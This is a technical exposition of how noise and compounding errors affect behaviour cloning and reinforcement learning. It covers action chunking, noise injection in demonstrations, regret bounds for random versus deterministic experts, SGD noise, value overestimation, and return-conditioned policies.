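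Randomness can serve the same purpose. If the policy chooses −ρx or +ρx by a coin flip at each step, each flip is equally likely to set x to zero, where it stays, or to multiply its size by 2ρ. After ten steps, the chance that any error remains is 1 in 1,024, but a remaining error would be very large. If the harm from a failure has an upper limit, this policy is usually worth the risk.

These strategies work because only one thing is unknown. They cannot help in the unstable systems with many coordinates, where the bound covers every type of policy. For the stable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for a wider class of random policies with smooth averages. Under a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, these policies' error over long horizons falls more slowly than the error on the expert's states as demonstrations are added.

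### Executing several actions at once

A more practical remedy is action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions from one observation and executes them before observing again. Most current robot policies use it. Using feedback less often can help if a learned policy's feedback magnifies errors, although control engineers usually regard acting without feedback as risky.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from compounding exponentially if the system is open-loop stable. As a simplified example, suppose the policy's response to an error can enlarge it fivefold, while the system on its own shrinks errors by 10% per step. A chunk of ℓ steps then reduces the error if 5 × 0.9^ℓ is below 1, which requires at least 16 steps.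 If the system halves errors at each step, three steps are enough. In general, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the magnification.

With chunks of this length, the squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The proof also assumes that the predicted actions match those of a policy that would be stable on some simulated system, though not necessarily on the real one. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action does not provide this protection.

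Zhang and colleagues tested chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions on a system like the one in the earlier simulation, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. Although every policy had a training error of at most one in a million, errors still grew exponentially in use when feedback was frequent. Chunking reduced this growth. In a simulated robot task requiring precise insertion, somewhat longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, but very long ones lowered it again. On a simulated running robot with no low-level controller to keep it stable, chunking severely hurt performance.

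Other researchers doubt that stability is the main reason chunks help real robots. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunks with "delayed" policies, which make a new prediction at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier.

In one worst-case model, an error of size d in the state can cause an equal error in the action, and together they make the next error 2d, so the error can grow by a factor of 2^T over T steps. If the policy instead takes k actions from one observation, each action adds at most d, so the error grows by at most a factor of k + 1 every k steps, or (k + 1)^{T/k} over the task. For 20 steps, choosing k = 5 reduces the factor from about a million to 1,296. A bound of the same order can be proved for a delayed policy, because older observations contain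 less accumulated error. Both results require the policy to predict the expert's later actions accurately from the earlier observation.

The table gives some of their success rates (%) on simulated tasks. The policy in the last column picks its delay at random at each step.

| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
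| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Fixed delays performed as well as chunks on the Libero tasks but not on Tool Hang, the insertion task, where random delays made up most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to an averaging effect, in which a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations, much like an ensemble of predictors.

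Human demonstrators also have memories, which most robot policies lack. In one Libero task, people paused for several steps after reaching a drawer handle. A policy given only the current image has no record of how long the pause has lasted, but a chunk of actions can contain the whole pause. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced human-like experts with experts whose actions depended only on the current state. Executing one action at a time then worked best in four simulated tasks with at least 200 demonstrations each. Policies given a long enough history also gained nothing from executing chunks.

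This conflicts with the insertion experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where chunks helped even though the expert again had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. The insertion experiment used less training data, which makes compounding errors larger. Its expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only the successful demonstrations can make the remaining actions depend on the past.

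*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) added a small error to one action in twelve simulated tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured whether the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs grew. Over 24 steps, the error clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the tested states in any task and clearly grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task. In most of the other states, it changed by less than a factor of two. Over eight steps, the error grew in 40% to 85% of states, because the gap tended to widen quickly and then level off.

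Letting the policy choose new actions after the disturbance often kept the error from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. The steady exponential decay in the theory therefore describes these tasks poorly. Action chunks clearly improve many robot policies, but the evidence does not establish that they do so mainly by letting the system's own stability reduce errors.

### Disturbing the expert on purpose

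The remaining solution is to change the demonstrations. In the example with two systems, the learner failed because p was always zero in the record. A few demonstrations with nonzero p would have shown how the expert corrects it.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, with behaviour cloning alone, the bound on the learned policy's error in use can grow in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. This holds if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out in every direction at each step after the first. The expert must also keep the system stable, and both policies must be smooth and deterministic, but the system need not be stable without the expert.

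Engineers can create some of this spread by adding noise to the expert's actions. The sloping corridor shows how much it can help. Suppose an operator always steers back by exactly 20% of the robot's offset, and a computer records her commands with a random error of about 1 centimetre. A learner estimates the 20% by least squares from forty walks of twenty steps. The variance of the estimate is roughly

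(variance of the recording error)/(sum of the squared offsets in the record)

If the floor shifts the robot by only about 0.1 centimetres per step, the robot hardly leaves the centre line, and the sum of the squared offsets is about 45 cm². The estimate then has a standard deviation of about 0.15. A policy that steers back by less than 15% magnifies errors on this floor, and the learner has a more than one in three chance of producing such a policy.

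If a motor also pushes the robot sideways at random by about 1 centimetre per step during the demonstrations, the sum rises to about 4,600 cm², the standard deviation falls to about 0.015, and the chance of an unstable policy drops below one in a thousand. The added noise does not change the recording error, but here it lowers the learner's epistemic error because it makes the operator show how she corrects larger offsets.

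*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known method of this kind. It adds Gaussian noise to the expert's actions and adjusts the noise level over several rounds to reduce the mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and those the learned policy will reach (*Bayesian Disturbance Injection*, 2021). When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than ordinary behaviour cloning. On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, whereas DAgger, which runs the learned policy and asks the expert what it should have done, ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert.

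Zhang and colleagues show that a single round with a fixed noise level can be enough, even on systems that are unstable without the expert. For noise of size σ_u below a limit set by the smoothness of the system and the policies, their bound on the squared deviation in use is proportional to

(T/σ_u²) × (squared error on the demonstrations)

so more noise, up to that limit, gives a better guarantee. The noise does not have to reach every direction equally. The system magnifies the injected noise in the same directions in which it would magnify the policy's mistakes, so the learner gets most data where it needs them most.

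This guarantee depends on two details. First, the system executes the noisy action but records the action the expert intended. Otherwise the learner would copy the noise. On the simulated runner, with noise that shifted each control by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, recording the noisy actions severely hurt performance, while recording the intended actions improved it.

Second, some demonstrations must be free of added noise. Suppose the expert moves to a target point and stays there. If the state has many coordinates, added noise almost always leaves the system some distance from the target, so a learner that sees only demonstrations with added noise may never learn what to do at the target itself. The guarantee assumes that half the demonstrations have no added noise. In the experiments, the exact share mattered little once enough demonstrations had it.

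With this mixture, one round of noisy demonstrations performed about as well on the simulated runner as five rounds of DAgger or DART. In the insertion task, adding noise to half of the 50 demonstrations also raised the success rate. However, adding noise works poorly with long chunks, because the policy then has to predict the expert's reactions to pushes that have not yet happened.

A robot that moves at random is also hard for a person to control. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) therefore adds the disturbances in simulation, around demonstrations people have already recorded, and matches the size of the disturbances to the learned policy's errors. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) instead trains a model of which observations and actions occur together in the demonstrations and generates new pairs from it.

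The benefit disappears if noise damages the demonstrations themselves. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) tested this on modular addition, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, using step-by-step demonstrations. Behaviour cloning sometimes learned faster or better with a small amount of noise than with clean demonstrations. With more noise and longer demonstrations, most demonstrations contained errors, and performance fell.

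## How noise in the data slows the learning of a policy

Noise disturbs a policy while it acts. It also disturbs the record that the policy came from, so a learner with noisy data starts out with larger epistemic errors. The simplest case is the estimate of a mean. If n independent observations each have noise of variance σ², their average has a variance of

σ²/n

For a learner with no other useful information, the epistemic variance that remains after n observations is proportional to the noise variance divided by n. Quadrupling the noise variance therefore harms the estimate as much as discarding three quarters of the observations.

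The formula for summed errors, Tσ² + T²τ², gives the effect on a long task. Suppose the robot again walks without wall sensors and its steering has an unknown constant offset. The engineers measure the sideways error of n single steps and subtract the average from every later step. This correction leaves an offset of variance τ² = σ²/n, so the variance of the total error is

Tσ² + T²σ²/n = Tσ²(1 + T/n)

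Here, noise affects both the outcomes and what the engineers learned from earlier outcomes. The table uses n = 100 and σ² = 1 cm².

| Steps (T) | Variance from noise during the walk (cm²) | Variance from noise in the record (cm²) | Total (cm²) | Share from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 91% |

A hundred measurements are plenty for a walk of ten steps but far too few for a walk of a thousand. The same formula applies to the long-term investor with 206 years of data and a 50-year horizon.

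If the engineers record 100 complete walks of T steps, they have 100T measurements of the same offset, and the total variance is Tσ²(1 + 1/100). The noise in the record then adds 1% to the variance however long the task is, so length alone does not cause the problem.

### Copying a steady expert and a random one

A cloned policy usually has many parameters, not just one offset, and its users care more about its return than about the accuracy of any single estimate. Foster and colleagues worked out how an expert's randomness affects the return in this case. Their learner receives n complete demonstrations and searches a class Π of candidate policies for the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is the same as minimising the log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a_t | s_t)) over all recorded steps. The class contains the expert's policy, and the return always lies between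 0 and R. Regret here means the expert's average return minus the clone's.

Suppose first that the expert is deterministic, so that she always takes the same action in the same state at a given step. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Ten times as many demonstrations make the bound ten times smaller. The bound holds however slippery the floor is, because the learner copies actions and does not have to predict where they lead.

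If the expert chooses some actions at random, the bound depends on how much those choices matter. Let V_t(s) be her expected remaining return in state s before she chooses, and Q_t(s, a) her expected remaining return once she has chosen action a. The relevant variance is

σ² = Σ_t E[(V_t(s_t) − Q_t(s_t, a_t))²]

where the average is over the expert's own walks. The regret is then at most a constant times

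√(σ²·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R·log(n)·log(|Π|/δ)/n

When σ² is zero, only the second term remains, and it matches the deterministic bound apart from a factor of log(n). Otherwise the first term eventually dominates, and it falls only as 1/√n. As explained earlier, σ² can't exceed the variance of the return.

For example, an expert may reach a fork and go left or right with equal probability. If the left route earns a return of 1 and the right route 0, her expected return before choosing is 0.5, and either choice changes it by 0.5, so σ² = 0.25. If both routes earn 1, σ² is zero, although her choice is just as hard to predict. Randomness in the expert's actions slows learning to the square-root rate only if it affects the return.

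### Why the rates differ

The fork also explains the two rates. The learner sees no rewards, so it can't tell which route is better and has to copy how often the operator takes each one. In 1,000 demonstrations, the share of left turns has a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016. If the operator goes left 484 times, the clone will go left 48.4% of the time and earn 0.484 instead of 0.5. No single demonstration can reveal this error, because an operator who goes left 48.4% of the time produces the same kinds of walks.

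If the operator is deterministic, one demonstration can rule out a wrong candidate policy. A candidate that differs from her on 1% of walks has a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, of matching her in all of 1,000 demonstrations. The candidates that remain after n demonstrations therefore differ from her on a share of walks proportional to 1/n.

Foster and colleagues' proof expresses this through the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

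D² = Σ_w (√P(w) − √Q(w))²

Here P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities that the expert and the clone produce the walk w. Choosing the candidate with the highest likelihood keeps D² to at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n for both kinds of expert, but the same D² can correspond to mistakes of very different sizes. If the expert never turns right and the clone does so 1% of the time, D² is about 0.01, which is about as large as the mistake. If the expert turns right 50% of the time and the clone 51%, the mistake is still 1 percentage point, but D² is only about 0.0001, so the mistake is about as large as the square root of D².

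The proof also shows why neither bound contains the number of steps. For a deterministic expert, it uses the probability that the expert and the clone disagree anywhere on a walk. They pass through the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The loss on a walk with a disagreement is at most R. Older analyses counted the mistakes at each step separately, which added a factor of T.

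The proof needs more care when the expert is random, because even two copies of her policy would often choose different actions. It instead adds up the differences V_t − Q_t along a walk. On the expert's walks, this sum has mean zero and variance σ², and it rarely exceeds a modest multiple of R. The regret is the average of the same sum on the clone's walks, and the Hellinger distance limits the difference between the two averages.

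No learning method can avoid the slower rate in general. For tasks with up to one point per step and any σ² between T and T², Foster and colleagues construct an example with three states, two actions and two candidate policies. On some version of this example, any method has at least a one in eight chance that its regret reaches a constant times √(σ²/n), even if the learner can question the expert during its own walks. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from a random expert therefore grows in proportion to T², compared with T for a deterministic expert.

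Tasks that allow recovery from mistakes are easier. If no single action changes the expected return by more than μ, then σ² is at most μ²T. With μ = 1 and T = 100, σ² is at most 100, compared with the 2,500 allowed by the bound on the variance of the return.

### The two rates in numbers

The table compares the rates without their constants, for R = 1, σ² = 0.25 and a class term, log(|Π|/δ), of 5. It leaves out the smaller second term for the random expert.

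| Demonstrations | Deterministic expert | Random expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.011 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0035 | 71 |

To reach a regret of 0.001, the learner needs about 5,000 demonstrations from the deterministic expert and 1.25 million from the random one.

The randomness of a nearly deterministic expert matters little when there are few demonstrations, but it eventually becomes the main source of error. With σ² = 0.0025, the square-root term at 1,000 demonstrations is 0.0035, which is less than the 0.005 that the learner would incur even with a deterministic expert. At 100,000 demonstrations, the square-root term is 0.00035, seven times the deterministic figure.

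Foster and colleagues tested only part of this theory in their experiments. Besides the simulated walking robot described earlier, Walker2d, they cloned a program that plays the Atari game BeamRider, in tasks of 50 to 500 steps. Regret did not grow with task length in either case, and it fell slightly for longer BeamRider games, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. However, the researchers made both experts deterministic by always using the average or most probable action. The results therefore support the claim that regret need not grow with the horizon, but they do not test the square-root rate, for which the evidence is mathematical.

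Two further tasks show why it matters that the class of policies is fixed. In one, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and its regret grew with the length of the sequence. Longer sequences needed a more complex expert, measured by the size of the network's weights, so the class term grew too. The second task, a driving game, showed the same pattern more weakly.

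### When the noise is a mistake

So far the clone has had to match the expert's behavior, including its randomness. But the randomness is often an error that the clone should not copy, such as a typo or an unsteady hand. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* models this with an expert whose action at each step has probability η of being drawn from a noise distribution. The learner sees only the noisy demonstrations but has to perform as well as the expert would without the noise.

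Even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution exactly, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow in proportion to

(1 − η)^−(T+2)

With a 5% chance of a mistake at each step, this factor is about 3 for 20 steps, 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200 steps. In the worst case, one mistake takes the demonstration away from the states the clean expert would have visited, and the rest of the record is of little use. Only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no mistakes. Noise alone causes this exponential penalty, since clean demonstrations in the same setting would carry no explicit penalty for length.

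The learner can avoid this problem by acting on its own and asking the noisy expert what she would do in each state it reaches. Her answers are still wrong 5% of the time, but a wrong answer no longer changes the next state. The number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the horizon. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many actions, the number of rounds does not depend on the horizon, and the learner does not need to know the noise distribution.

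In the experiment on modular addition, a small transformer had to add 31 numbers step by step. When the expert had a 20% chance of an error at each symbol and produced only noise after its first error, behaviour cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions. Two standard methods in which the expert is queried about the learner's own attempts also failed. The version based on the theory reached perfect accuracy. Unlike in the standard methods, the learner in this version always takes its most probable action during practice, as it will in use.

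In a second experiment, a larger language model taught a smaller one to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers made the teacher's choice of words so random that it solved none of the problems, down from 60% at the normal setting. One variant of the recommended method still taught the student something useful, while the other methods did not. A very noisy teacher can evidently retain useful information, but whether the student can extract it depends on how it queries the teacher.

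### Learning from rewards

Without an expert, a learner must learn from its own experience which actions lead to a high return. Noise in the transitions and rewards slows this learning. For example, a robot may have to cross a slippery patch many times before it knows whether the route is worth taking.

Many algorithms with proven guarantees handle this by optimism. They estimate the value of each action, add a bonus large enough to cover the likely error, and take the action with the highest sum. Suppose the remaining return lies between 0 and T and the learner has tried an action n times in some state. If it assumes the worst possible noise, it needs a bonus of about T/√n. If it measures the variance v of the estimated values of the states that followed, a bonus of about

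√(v/n) + T/n

is enough, leaving out constants and logarithms. With T = 20, v = 1 and n = 100, the first bonus is 2 and the second 0.3. If the outcomes never vary, the bonus falls to T/n. This is the same change from a square-root rate to a 1/n rate that separated the random expert from the deterministic one.

Smaller bonuses mean fewer wasted actions. Researchers measure the waste by the total regret, the reward lost over all attempts while the learner is still learning. For a task with S states and A actions, the best guarantees are roughly

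Total regret ≤ √(SA × Var) + a remainder

where Var adds up, over all steps so far, the variance that each transition contributes to the expected future reward. If each of K walks contributes v, then Var = Kv, and the average regret per walk is √(SAv/K). The noise variance again stands over the number of observations, under a square root.

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, proved the first optimal guarantee of this form for tasks that continue indefinitely without a reset. In a deterministic environment, Var is zero and the total regret is almost constant however long the learner continues, whereas the regret of an earlier variance-aware algorithm for such tasks still grew with the square root of time. The remainder depends on how much the total reward can differ between starting states. If the learner knows this range in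 advance, the remainder grows in proportion to it. Zamir and colleagues also proved that, without that knowledge, no algorithm can avoid a remainder that grows with the square of the range.

Large tasks have too many states to treat each one separately, so the learner has to describe them by a smaller number of features, d. In a linear model, rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. Until recently, the variance-aware guarantees of efficient algorithms for this model contained a term proportional to K^(1/4), which kept growing even when nothing was random. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) removes it. The new bound is

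d√(T × Var) + d⁵T⁴

up to logarithms. Var can be calculated for the best policy or for the policies that the learner actually used, whichever gives the smaller value.

The remainder no longer grows with K, apart from logarithmic factors, but with ten features and twenty steps it is 16 billion points. The learner can lose at most 20 points per walk, so the guarantee would still hold if it lost all 20 on each of its first 800 million walks. Such bounds describe how regret grows in the long run, but they are a poor guide to how much practice a real robot needs.

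Noise also matters less if the best action is clearly better than the others. If the noise has variance v, the learner needs about v/Δ² tries to detect a difference of Δ between two actions. Each try of the worse action loses Δ in reward, so the total loss is about v/Δ. *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026) proves a bound with this dependence on variance for a type of algorithm that learns values directly, without a model of the transitions. When there is no noise, a simplified form of the bound grows with 1/Δ^(1/3) instead of 1/Δ. Making the smallest difference between actions a thousand times smaller would then raise the bound only tenfold.

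Noise slows learning even if the learner already knows the transition probabilities. In that setting, *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves upper and lower regret bounds of about √(SAvK), where v measures the variance of the losses along a walk. Noisy feedback about rewards alone is therefore enough to force the square-root rate in the worst case.

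A long horizon, by contrast, need not slow learning. In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered tasks with a total reward of at most 1 and the same transition probabilities at every step. Their algorithm has a total regret of about √(SAK) + S⁸A³, regardless of the number of steps. The first term is the same as for a series of one-step decisions. As in behaviour cloning, the result depends on a fixed range for the return and a single set of unknowns that every step helps to estimate. If the transition probabilities differ from step to step, a longer task has more unknowns to learn, and the regret must generally grow with the horizon.

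### The limit of the penalty

All these penalties shrink toward zero with enough data of the right kind. The blind robot's total variance, Tσ²(1 + T/n), approaches Tσ² as n grows. For a walk of 1,000 steps, noise in the record multiplies the variance by 11 with 100 measurements but adds only 1% with 100,000. More data does not reduce the noise during the walk, just as it did not for the fair coin.

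The penalty vanishes only if the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the truth. For a cloned policy, this means that the policy class must contain the policy the learner is supposed to copy. The noise must also average out or be something the learner can correct for. If an operator's hand shakes equally to both sides, the errors average out, but if it always pulls slightly to the left, they do not, and more data on her steering would only make the learner more certain of the wrong angle.

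## Errors that noise leaves behind after training has converged

With enough data of the right kind, noise in the record stops harming a well-specified learner. This result applies to the best policy that the data support, but training may never settle on that policy, or its objective may favour a different one. A policy can then keep an error long after its training loss has stopped falling. Noise contributes to such errors in at least five ways, some of which involve noise from outside the environment.

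### A small bias under a high noise floor

Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 55% chance of heads. Its log loss is −ln 0.55 ≈ 0.598 when the coin lands heads and −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.799 when it lands tails, for an average of 0.698 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.) A perfect model would have an average loss of 0.693. In general,

average log loss = entropy of the outcome + Kullback–Leibler divergence

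where the divergence is between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy is the noise floor, which no model can get below. The divergence comes from the model's epistemic error, and here it is only 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the loss.

If a model predicts heads with probability 0.55 for a fair coin, its expected loss over 1,000 steps is about 5 nats above the minimum, and a simulation that uses the model will produce 550 heads on average instead of 500. For a small bias d in the probability of heads, the excess loss is about 2d² per step, while the expected surplus of heads after T steps is dT. A small bias therefore barely raises the loss per step but can produce a large surplus over many steps.

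| Steps | Total loss gap (nats) | Expected surplus of heads | Standard deviation of heads for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 50 |

If the coin had two heads, the noise floor would be zero. A model that gave heads a 99.5% chance would have the same gap of 0.005 nats, but that gap would be its entire loss, so an engineer could see the model was still imperfect. With squared error, the floor is the noise variance, which is why single-step tests could miss the blind robot's steering offset.

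Noise makes this error hard to detect but does not cause it. The error accumulates in the predicted number of heads only if it keeps the same sign. If the model said 55% on half of the tosses and 45% on the other half, the total loss gap would still be 5 nats, but the model's expected number of heads would be correct.

The simplest remedy is to check something other than the loss. The loss on a single toss varies by about 0.1 nats in either direction, so an engineer who knows the floor exactly needs about 1,600 new tosses before the gap between the model's loss and the floor is twice its standard error. She needs only about 400 if she compares the model's average prediction with the share of heads. To check a policy, she can run it for the full length of the task and measure the return.

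More training can also remove the bias, although noise makes this harder. A common training method changes the model's log-odds of heads in proportion to its prediction minus the outcome, which is 0.55 after tails and −0.45 after heads. These average 0.05, a correction in the right direction, but the correction from any single toss is about ten times larger and often has the wrong sign.

### A learning rate that never falls

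Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each update, the training program estimates the slope of the loss from a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch, and changes the parameters by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. In the simplest case there is a single parameter θ, which should equal the mean of observations y with noise variance σ². For a loss of half the squared error, and one observation per update, the rule is

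θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η(θ_t − y_t)

Each update removes a share η of the current error and adds η times the new noise. This is the equation for the robot's distance from the centre line, with a = 1 − η and noise of variance η²σ². The variance of the error therefore levels off at η²σ²/(1 − a²), which equals

ησ²/(2 − η)

With η = 0.1, the remaining variance is σ²/19, the same as for a plain average of 19 observations. The variance stays at that level even after a million observations, because each new observation replaces a tenth of the estimate. The estimate is correct on average but keeps fluctuating around the true value.

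| Learning rate η | Observations in a plain average with the same variance | Updates needed to reduce an initial error to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 4,600 |

A lower learning rate gives a more accurate final estimate but corrects a bad start more slowly. The difference in accuracy matters most for long tasks. If the engineers estimate the blind robot's steering offset with a plain average of 10,000 measured steps, the estimate's error adds 10% to the variance of a 1,000-step walk. If they instead use SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.1, the total variance is about 54 times the variance from noise during the walk alone.

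Several remedies exist for this simple case. With a rate of 1/t at update t, θ is exactly the plain average of all the observations so far. The program can also keep the rate constant and maintain a running average of the parameters,

θ̃_{t+1} = (1 − κ)θ̃_t + κθ_{t+1}

which researchers call an exponential moving average. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the averaged parameter is as accurate as a plain average of about 218 observations. Larger minibatches help too, since a minibatch of B observations divides the remaining variance by B, but each update then requires B times as much computation.

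The formula requires observations that vary even when θ is correct. If every y equaled the mean, the error would shrink to zero at any constant rate between 0 and 2. In a neural network, this variation can arise without a noisy environment, because a network that does not fit every state perfectly will receive different corrections from different minibatches even if every recorded action is right.

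### Rewards that swing while the loss is steady

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, studied how these small movements affect a policy over a long task. They cloned an expert that controls Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, using 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. To rule out other explanations, they made the environment and the expert deterministic and gave the learner a type of network that could represent the expert's policy.

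The cloning loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward over 1,000-step runs swung widely, even between consecutive updates. The researchers also shifted the parameters of one well-performing policy slightly in two directions that SGD might have taken. The loss changed smoothly, but the reward changed so erratically that they call its landscape fractal.

They then tried 278 variations of the training set-up. Different architectures, larger networks and standard regularization did not stop the swings. Larger minibatches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced them but made training much slower. An exponential moving average of the parameters worked best and did not lower performance in any set-up they tried. The swings also persisted when the learner received new demonstrations at every update, so the finite-data penalty can't explain them.

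The noise in these experiments came from the random choice of minibatches. Block and colleagues argue that the closed loop magnifies the effects of this noise, much as a slope magnified the robot's offset from the centre line. They suggest that training keeps moving the parameters between policies with almost the same loss, some of which magnify errors far more than others.

They illustrate the effect with a one-parameter policy and a reward with a cliff. While θ is within ε of the correct value, the reward falls only slightly with the error, but beyond that it drops to a large negative value, as when a walking robot loses its balance. Suppose σ = 1 and the cliff is at ε = 0.2. With normally distributed noise and a constant learning rate of 0.1, θ is over the cliff 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the moving average with κ = 0.01. Their average squared errors are 0.053 and 0.005, a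 difference that would be hard to notice in a noisy loss.

Averaging helps only to the extent that the learning rate is too high. In this simple model, it is no better than lowering the learning rate at the best possible pace. But deep networks often learn better with higher rates, so Block and colleagues recommend averaging instead of relying only on a lower rate. The swings also vary between tasks and were milder on some of the other simulated robots, including a humanoid.

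They found a similar effect in a language model with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. At one point in training, the model continued an opening in which a boy and his dog find a ball with a fight over the ball. A few updates later, given the same opening, it had the two share the ball, and a few updates after that it had them fight again. The validation loss changed very little over these updates.

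### The highest of several noisy estimates

An agent that learns from rewards usually estimates the value of several actions and picks the action with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high. For example, if ten actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.54 too high on average. With two actions it is 0.56 too high, and with a hundred it is 2.5 too high.

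The bias can change the agent's choices because it is larger where there are more actions or noisier estimates. Raising every value by the same amount would not change them. Suppose one route leads a robot to a place with a single action worth 1 point, and another leads to a place with ten actions worth 0.8 each. The observed values have a standard deviation of 1, and the robot averages them with a constant learning rate of 0.1, so its estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The highest of the ten estimates then averages 0.8 + 1.54 × 0.23 ≈ 1.15, so the robot will usually prefer the worse route.

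The bias accumulates over successive steps because training bases each state's estimate on the highest estimate for the next state. If each of the 19 later choices in a twenty-step corridor added 0.35 points, the estimate for the first action would be almost 7 points too high.

The upward bias disappears if the errors in the estimates do. Lowering the learning rate over time removes these errors in small problems, provided that the agent keeps trying every action. The agent can also choose an action using one set of estimates and take that action's value from a second, independent set. The second estimate is right on average for whichever action the agent chose.

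Large networks keep making errors, so many methods deliberately lower their value estimates. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, does this for a method that trains two networks. The critic estimates the values of actions, and the actor is a policy that learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Under a mild assumption about the distribution of the critic's values, the overestimate is at most

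(γ/2α̃) × E[max over a′ of σ²(s′, a′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to the next step's value, and σ² is a variance parameter for the critic's distribution of values. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the bound. The number α̃ is smaller when the actor exploits the critic's estimates more fully.

The remedy is to train the critic on

r + γ(μ − βσ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the critic predicts for the next state and action, and β sets the amount of pessimism. (The full method also includes a bonus for random actions.) The actor maximises the same pessimistic value. Unlike the agents in the cliff experiment, which learned the spread of the whole return, this critic learns only the spread that one step adds.

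Özalp's method had the highest final score on four of nine simulated control tasks, with five runs each. Two established methods, which both train two critics and use the lower estimate, had the highest scores on the other five. Replacing the noise penalty in Özalp's method with the lower of two critics' estimates reduced its score on eight of the nine tasks. Özalp takes this as evidence that pessimism should depend on noise and not on ignorance, since penalising unfamiliar actions discourages exploration. The results of the two established methods make that conclusion less certain.

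The right amount of pessimism also differed greatly between tasks, and Özalp had to find it by trial. Raising the penalty β from 0 to 0.5 increased the score on a hopping robot from 1,132 to 3,364. It lowered the score from 266 to −78 on a task of landing a spacecraft in strong wind, one of the few tasks with a really noisy environment.

Six of the nine tasks were deterministic, although Özalp calls the variance aleatoric. In those six, the training targets varied mostly because the policy kept changing and exploiting small errors in the critic. Noise in transitions and rewards adds to the overestimation, but approximation errors can cause it without any such noise.

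### Luck that looks like skill

Some methods avoid value estimates. They train a model to predict which action an agent took, given the state and the return it later achieved. To use the model as a policy, an engineer inputs the current state and a high target return, and the agent takes the predicted action. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is the best-known example.

Suppose the robot can take 6 points for certain or a gamble that gives 10 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The gamble yields only 3 points on average, but the robot took it in every recorded run that returned 10. If the engineer asks for a return of 10, the model therefore predicts the gamble with certainty. If the choice comes up at every step, the policy earns on average 3 points less per step than it would by taking the certain reward.

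No amount of data corrects this, because the prediction is accurate, and the runs that earned 10 points did include the gamble. The mistake is to treat an action that preceded a good outcome as the action most likely to produce one.

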